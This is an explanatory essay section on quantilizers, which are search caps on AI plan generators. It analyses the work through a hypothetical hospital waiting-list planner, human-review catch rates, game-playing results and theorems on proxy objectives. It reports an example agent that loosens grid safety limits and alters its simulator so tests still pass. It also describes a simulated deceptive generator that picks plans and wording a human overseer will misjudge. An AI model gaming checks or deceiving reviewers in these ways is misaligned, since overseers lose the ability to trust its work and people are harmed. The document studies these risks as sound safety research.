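A stricter cap makes harmful proposals rarer, and people may then catch a smaller share of them. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant some tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Immediately after such a failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may well be smaller.

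Suppose the hospital manager behaves the same way. With q = 0.01, 1 proposal in 10 is harmful, so she may have a recent failure in mind and catch half of the harmful ones. Her chance of adopting a harmful plan is 23% per decision. With q = 0.1, only 1 proposal in 100 is harmful. If her catch rate falls to 9%, her chance of adopting a harmful plan is 4.5% per decision, compared with 2.5% if she had stayed alert. The larger q still cuts the risk by a factor of five, but a designer who treated the cap and the review as independent safeguards would have expected a factor of nine.

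People also naturally come to trust a system with a long record of good proposals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and on those the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

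Attention may decline over months too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes written with AI and to 46% for changes with no detectable use of AI, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Fewer comments might also mean the code had improved.

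Feedback may keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw how their solutions had done after their first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice with the interface could account for some of that. A hospital could do the same by mixing known harmful plans into the proposals and telling the manager afterwards which ones she missed. This would also roughly measure her catch rate. If she caught 40 of 50 planted plans, her true rate could be about 67% to 89%.

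### Whether familiar plans are easier to check

A plan that people might have written is easier to review. The manager knows what tends to go wrong with weekend clinics and can ask someone who has run them. If a plan depended on steps no human planner would think of, she would have little to compare it with.

Experts miss many errors in ordinary plans. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which physicians reviewing each other's radiotherapy plans in meetings missed 45% of the simulated errors. A manager reviewing human-typical plans could easily miss a similar share.

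Familiarity could also make the person choosing less careful. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people who helped an AI agent plan everyday tasks could fix visibly poor plans, but sometimes made good ones worse. It suggests that people judged the risk poorly because they may notice danger only when a plan is of fairly low quality. This evidence is indirect, since the study compares good plans with poor ones, not typical plans with unusual ones. Still, a plan that looks like everyday work is unlikely to raise the suspicion that a clumsy one would.

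Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where people checked the work of a web-browsing AI agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. Of three designs compared, participants found errors least often with a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the comparisons are rough.

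In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people an AI system's step-by-step plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained one plausible error, such as a missing step, and people's feedback was generally less accurate on these. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions before giving feedback. This group accepted flawed plans least often, but the difference from people who answered no questions was not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the questions were associated with less accurate feedback. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for using such questions.

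If familiarity does lower scrutiny, many of the harmful plans a cap removes are ones a manager would have caught anyway. Suppose half of an uncapped generator's harmful plans look strange, and she catches 90% of those but only 40% of the ones that look normal. She misses 35% of the harmful plans. If a cap excludes all the strange-looking ones and leaves the rest unchanged, the number of harmful plans that get past her falls by only a seventh.

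That arithmetic depends on unusual plans looking unusual. A generator that searches hard for plans with high predicted approval will find some that no planner would write but that look normal to the manager. The cap protects against these plans in a way her review can't, which is probably the best reason to combine the two.

The manager can also reject every proposal, which matters most when a harm is common. If 99% of proposals drop follow-up appointments, all five in a set will do so 95% of the time, and rejecting the whole set is then her only protection. People seem reluctant to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped, but participants with AI advice still said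 "I don't know" far less often than those without it. It might help to list the hospital's current practice as an option, so that she can reject every new plan by choosing it.

### The short-output objection

One critic argues that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a short output, and that limiting output length was never a satisfactory way to control a powerful AI. According to this critic, a quantilizer that keeps the top 2^−n of all possible strategies does about as well on any goal as a system that always finds the best strategy but can write only n bits, though one of them may need a fixed number of extra bits to match the other.

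The proof first shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the best strategy that takes n bits to describe. Suppose a random strategy can amount to following a short set of instructions, for example by typing a program into a computer and carrying out whatever it prints. Any n-bit strategy then makes up at least 2^−(n+c) of all random strategies, for some constant c, because a random string of bits has about that chance of starting with its description. The best n-bit strategy and everything that scores at least as well therefore fill at least the top 2^−(n+c) of the ranking, so a quantilizer that keeps only that top share always picks one of them.

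The other half of the proof shows that the short-output optimizer is at least as good as the quantilizer. A short program can generate a fixed, random-looking list of strategies. About 1 in 2^n of the entries belongs to the top 2^−n fraction, which the quantilizer picks from, so the first 10 × 2^n entries almost certainly contain one. Writing down its position takes about n + 4 bits, and the program that generates the list takes a fixed number more. An optimizer with that much output can name that strategy or a better one.

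Nobody would want to quantilize random strategies. Nearly all random movements of a coffee-making robot would leave it twitching on the floor, so only an extremely small q would produce any coffee. If people operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that picks at random from the best quarter of imitations of them (q = 0.25) will do better than they do. It is still equivalent to an optimizer with a two-bit output, but those bits only choose among things people do with a joystick. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its base distribution.

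In the hospital example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is roughly equivalent to an optimizer that chooses among 128 plans drawn from human planners by writing a 7-bit number. The optimizer proposes a plan that strikes patients off whenever the 128 include one, which happens 12% of the time. The quantilizer proposes such a plan 10% of the time. If the optimizer used its seven bits to choose from a list of random text instead, it would find nothing readable.

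The objection regains some force when the base distribution comes from a learned model. The first half of the proof requires every short program to have a probability that halves with each extra bit. Human behaviour doesn't meet this condition, but the ideal Bayesian imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyse comes close, which is why a small KL budget could allow simple, inhuman behaviour. Selection also accumulates, so fifty decisions at q = 0.01 allow a total of 332 bits, and the manager's own choices among five proposals can add another 116. Selecting among separate human plans can't construct a new one, but it can favour plans that are harmless alone but harmful together.

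If the generator has its own goals, as the simulated deceptive AI in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* does, it may choose plans and wording that the manager will misjudge. The rate at which she catches ordinary mistakes then no longer applies, and the cap holds only if something outside the generator's control does the sampling.

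## What is given up in usefulness

A strict cap on search makes harmful proposals rarer, but it also makes the typical proposal worse. How much worse depends on how widely human plans vary in quality and on whether people would ever write the plan the hospital needs.

### What a looser cap buys

Suppose the forecast waits of the 9,990 honest hospital plans follow a bell curve with an average of 14 weeks and a standard deviation of 1.25 weeks, and that for these plans the forecast is a fair measure of quality. Suppose also that a plan that strikes patients off does 50 times as much harm as an improvement of one standard deviation does good. The table measures quality in standard deviations above the average human plan:

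| q | Average quality of the top fraction, ignoring the harmful plans | Forecast wait | Chance of a plan that strikes patients off | Average value after counting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.0 weeks | 0.1% | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 11.8 weeks | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10.7 weeks | 10% | −2.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 9.8 weeks | 100% | −50 |

The risk rises tenfold with each row, but the forecast wait improves by only 2.2 weeks, then 1.1, then 0.9. A q of about 0.1 is best for this hospital. The hospital cannot achieve the waits in the last row, because the ten harmful plans fill the whole top fraction.

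A quantilizer's guarantee is the average score of the top fraction q of human plans minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm of a human plan. If plan quality follows a bell curve, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee when k is about 0.047 standard deviations. For q = 0.01 to be best, k must be about 14 times smaller, and for q = 0.001, about 12 times smaller still. Each tenfold cut in q, which lets the generator search harder, therefore requires much better evidence that human plans are safe and brings a smaller gain.

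The returns from searching harder are different if outstanding plans are more common than a bell curve would predict. The next table compares the bell curve with two distributions that have heavier tails, with quality again measured in standard deviations above the average. In the power law, the chance that a plan exceeds a given quality is inversely proportional to the cube of that quality.

| Plans kept | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
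|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 6.9 | 15.6 |

With the power law, a tenfold looser cap is worthwhile if human plans do about 4.6 times less hidden harm. Research ideas may well be like this, with a few worth far more than all the others, and a strict cap would then give up a lot of usefulness. But if the heavy tail in the scores comes from huge errors, a looser cap brings no benefit. The designer has to check some of the top-scoring plans by other means to find out which is the case.

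Even a very heavy tail doesn't justify removing the cap altogether. The top fraction q of plans contributes q times its average score to the overall average. If the overall average is finite, this contribution shrinks to zero as q does, so the penalty k/q eventually outgrows the top fraction's average score. According to *When to use quantilization*, unlimited search could have the best guarantee only if that score rose faster than 1/q as q shrank, which would be a pathological case.

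### The cost of drawing plans

Once a quantilizer's cut-off score is known, it has to draw about 1/q plans to find one that passes. If drafting and scoring a hospital plan costs 10 pence, one proposal costs about £1 at q = 0.1, £10 at q = 0.01 and £100 at q = 0.001. Finding the cut-off costs more, but the hospital pays for it only once per kind of task. For q = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 plans has about 100 above the cut-off, which is enough to set the fraction kept to within about 10% of q.

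Each extra bit of optimization strength doubles the number of draws. On the bell curve, moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 requires ten times as many draws per proposal and improves each proposal by 0.7 standard deviations. For this reason, Jermyn concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing is probably uncompetitive, and that a developer who wanted more capability would do better to train a bigger model for longer.

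One reader suggested training a student model on the selected plans. The student would produce a plan of similar quality in a single draw, so the developer would pay for the sampling only during training. This would save a lot of money, but the student would make its own errors in imitating the plans, so the 1/q limit would no longer be guaranteed.

### Plans that people would almost never write

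If people would produce the best plan for some task once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in ten million. Proposing it reliably would require a q of about one in a billion, and at 10 pence a draft each proposal would cost £100 million. The cap would also give little protection, because any harm that appears in more than one human plan in a billion could then appear in every proposal. This q allows a divergence from human plans of 20.7 nats, slightly more than the 20 nats at which Cohen and colleagues' simulated teacher learned to say nothing.

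Some plans are rare only because they are long. Suppose a plan involves 30 decisions, and half of all competent people would get each one right. Only about one person in a billion would get all 30 right. If someone can check each decision as it comes, the generator can choose from the top half of the options at each step, and it needs about 60 draws instead of a billion. But like any cap on separate steps, this gives no useful limit on a harm that depends on all 30 decisions.

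A cap on search leaves many difficult tasks within reach, provided that people can recognize progress. It rules out tasks that require a step nobody would think of, and tasks where nobody can judge a partial result. A cap based on approval is less restrictive than one based on imitation, because people can recognize good ideas they would never have had. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of software developers, who can often see that a test covers an important case even if they wouldn't have thought to write it.

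### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Games are a good place to measure the trade-off, because researchers can score both how well a system plays and how often it predicts the moves of human players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with models that imitate people and added a search for better moves. The search ran through 50 simulated continuations per move, and a setting called c_puct controlled how strongly it stayed tied to the imitator. A smaller value means a looser tie. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly:

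| Players | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A little search made the models both stronger and more like people. At some settings they won more than 90% of games against the imitator they started from and still predicted human moves better than it did. With a looser tie to the imitator, they became less human-like again. Search probably helped because people plan ahead, especially strong players, and pure imitation copies this badly. The tie that gave the best predictions of human moves was also looser for stronger chess players. This suggests that a small amount of search may not make a plan generator's proposals less human-like, because it makes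 up for the imitator's weaknesses. Jacob and colleagues had these systems play only other programs, not people.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need each other's help to gain it. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. For this version, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a search method that maximizes the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from a model that imitates human players. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an equal share is about 0.14. If the maximization is exact and λ = 0.1, an action that adds 0.1 to the expected score becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to its alternatives, as it is under the imitation model. When λ = 0.001, an action that adds only 0.01 becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

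With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders about 6% better than a search with no penalty and scored about 5% more, so the penalty slightly improved play. But even the search with no penalty considered at most 30 likely actions sampled from the human imitator, so none of these systems could choose a move that people would almost never make.

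Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined the method with self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. They entered four systems in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one system, and nobody knew which player was the machine. These were the results among participants with at least five games:

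| System | How it learned | Average score | Rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Finding the best reply to a human imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus beats the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clearer. An earlier version of DORA was superhuman in a two-player form of the game, but it had learned habits from self-play that the other players in a seven-player game didn't share.

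Diplodocus is weaker evidence for staying close to human behaviour than it looks, because its own moves were hardly capped. When it predicted the other players, it assumed a mixture of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1. When it chose its own moves, it used 0.0001 after the first turn. At that setting, one extra thousandth of a point outweighs a 22,000-fold difference in how common a move is among people. The human data mostly gave Diplodocus an accurate picture of the people around it. A hospital also needs accurate forecasts of people, since its plan works only if surgeons, patients and family doctors respond as the plan expects. It could get them by improving the model behind the forecasts, whatever cap it puts on the plans.

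### Answers that people would not have tried

Go shows how a cap can reduce usefulness when cooperation doesn't matter. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page on the system's history, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's calculation of how likely a player was to choose the move. A quantilizer that sampled from human moves with q = 0.01 would have played it at most 1 time in 100, however highly it scored. It would have needed q = 0.0001 to play it every time.

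Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, was just as improbable, according to Google DeepMind. So a person can make a move that players in general would very rarely make. A base distribution built from the most careful work of the best experts would give such moves a higher probability, but the developer would have far fewer examples to train it on.

AlphaGo's successors moved further from human play. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an account by the head of Google DeepMind of the ten years since the match, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and became arguably the strongest Go player in history. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat the best specialized programs of the time. In these games, a cap based on human moves would have weakened play without any benefit, because the score was exactly what the designers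 wanted, a win under the rules, and there was no hidden harm for the cap to limit.

The same reasoning applies to some scientific work. Hassabis says AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for more efficient algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Mathematicians can check such a method exactly, so it doesn't matter how strange it looks. But a test of whether a proposed drug or a change to a power grid works may miss its other effects.

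A proposal can be useful without being novel, though. In another of Hassabis's examples, an AI co-scientist analysed decades of literature and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had already spent years developing and testing. Since people had reached the same hypothesis, a cap on search need not have excluded it, and the benefit was the time saved. These examples are a company's descriptions of its own products, and they don't show how often its systems' useful answers were ones that people would not have tried.

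### How much constraint is the right amount

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's paper on catastrophe gives the most formal argument that a cap can increase usefulness. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and an agent receives a proxy for them. The agent knows its environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The paper compares the agent's performance with two benchmarks. The contemporary value is the best a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the preferences, which is roughly what the designer has before using the AI. The primordial value is what the designer gets when a very capable agent perfectly optimizes an objective unrelated to the preferences. The paper assumes that the primordial value is much lower and defines a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between the two.

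In one example, an agent that runs an energy grid's software is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, and the risk of a serious blackout grows. The designer could forbid this if they thought of it, but there are too many such failures to list in advance.

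Their first theorem gives the least information about the preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between a coin flip that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability slightly above the primordial value. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to identify enough of them to include an achievable one.

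If the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy then needs 4 billion bits. Someone who marks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so supplying them all would take at least 4 billion comparisons, more than 10,000 times the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure could be far higher, because describing one outcome in the grid example might take terabytes.

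The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Real preferences aren't like this, since someone who objects to striking off 40 patients also objects to striking off 41. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a value, and p then becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could stay tiny, but their argument is for a case where similar outcomes are achievable in exactly the same environments. If different members of a group are achievable in different environments, the agent might nearly always be able to reach one of them. With p = 0.5 the example needs only 8 bits. So the theorem is a serious warning about preferences that are hard to describe simply, but a much weaker one about tasks where people can describe broad classes of acceptable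 results.

The paper's positive result, Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent that maximizes λ times the proxy score minus its KL divergence from a starting mix of policies. λ is the optimization pressure, so a larger λ means a looser cap. However little information a proxy can carry, there is some proxy and some positive λ that beat the contemporary value, as long as some policies in the starting mix are truly better than others.

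The proof calculates how fast true value rises as λ increases from 0, where the agent follows the starting mix. For a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus unrelated noise, the rate is that multiple times the variance of true value within the mix. This is positive, so a small increase in λ raises true value. The proof doesn't show how large the gain is or at what λ it ends. The theorem's starting mix consists of the best uninformed policies, not human behaviour, but this step of the proof also works for other mixes.

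When a proxy's errors aren't just noise, the same calculation gives the covariance between score and true value. At the hospital, plans that strike patients off the waiting list make up 0.1% of plans, and their forecast wait is six weeks, which is 6.4 standard deviations better than average. The covariance is positive, and a small amount of search gives better proposals than imitating the planners, unless one such plan does more than about 156 times as much harm as a one-standard-deviation improvement does good. In that case, even the gentlest KL-limited search on this score makes the proposals worse, and the hospital should fix the score first.

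Marklund and colleagues accept that a constraint also limits how valuable a system can be. They suggest that the designer could instead keep updating the proxy while the agent works, by giving feedback on its actions, letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and letting it learn from the environment what people want. Their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance, so they don't show whether this would be enough.

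### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper on quantilizers proposes a way to give up less usefulness. MIRI describes this "targeted-impact" quantilization as requiring the system to have a low impact only in a specified domain, rather than overall. The system could then get more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

Suppose each hospital plan consists of changes to patient records and changes to clinic timetables. The generator may make no change to records more than ten times as likely as human planners do, but it can choose the best timetable it can find, however unusual. Any expected harm that depends only on the records is then at most ten times the human level, by the same proof as for an ordinary quantilizer. The hospital still gets the full benefit of the search for timetables.

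This cap works only if the designer knows where the harm can occur. It would not block a timetable that closes the clinic for complicated cases, and a generator that searches timetables without limit is likely to find one. It would also fail to block a harm that depends on a combination of records and timetables.

Jermyn doubted that targeted impact was a real improvement. He wrote in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that he couldn't see where the gain came from, because the condition at the end of that part of Taylor's paper was exactly the same as the one for ordinary quantilizers and so seemed to produce the same algorithm. He asked readers to correct him, but the replies didn't settle the question. If he is right, the gain can come only from what the designer assumes about harm, for example that a plan's intended effects are harmless however large they are. The split hospital plan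 uses a different rule, but it relies on the same kind of assumption.

### What a developer loses to competitors

Suppose two companies sell plan generators to hospitals, and both draw from the same base distribution, the first with q = 0.1 and the second with q = 0.01. The second company's plan scores better 95% of the time, and its forecast wait is about a week shorter. In the example at the start of this section, its plans are also far worse once the harm is counted, but a manager comparing the two proposals sees only the forecasts. The first company, which limits its search more, loses the sale unless the hospital can check outcomes later or the seller pays for the damage.

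The stricter company uses less compute here, since it draws a tenth as many plans. It is at a disadvantage against a rival whose generator was trained by reinforcement learning to score highly. That generator can produce a high-scoring plan in one draw, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs ten draws for every proposal.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects satisficers and quantilizers. It predicts "a significant performance cost" because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and it doesn't expect their benefits to justify that loss. Developers' choices fit this judgement. Lambert's group left even a small KL penalty out of its final recipe because it lowered the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems.

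The objection is strongest when the cap applies to every task. A developer could leave the search free where an exact check exists, as in matrix multiplication, and cap it where a score stands in for human judgement. This would avoid much of the loss of usefulness in the fields where unusual answers have most clearly helped. The remaining loss would fall on tasks like the waiting list, where part of an uncapped rival's lead may come from errors in the score. The developer would still need to sort the tasks correctly, and would have a commercial reason to call a check exact when it isn't.

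A developer can also spend money on improving the base distribution instead of loosening the cap. If the average plan improves by 0.9 standard deviations, the hospital gains as much as it would by moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01, and no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But a model that imitates people can improve this way only until its typical plan is as good as the best plans people write.
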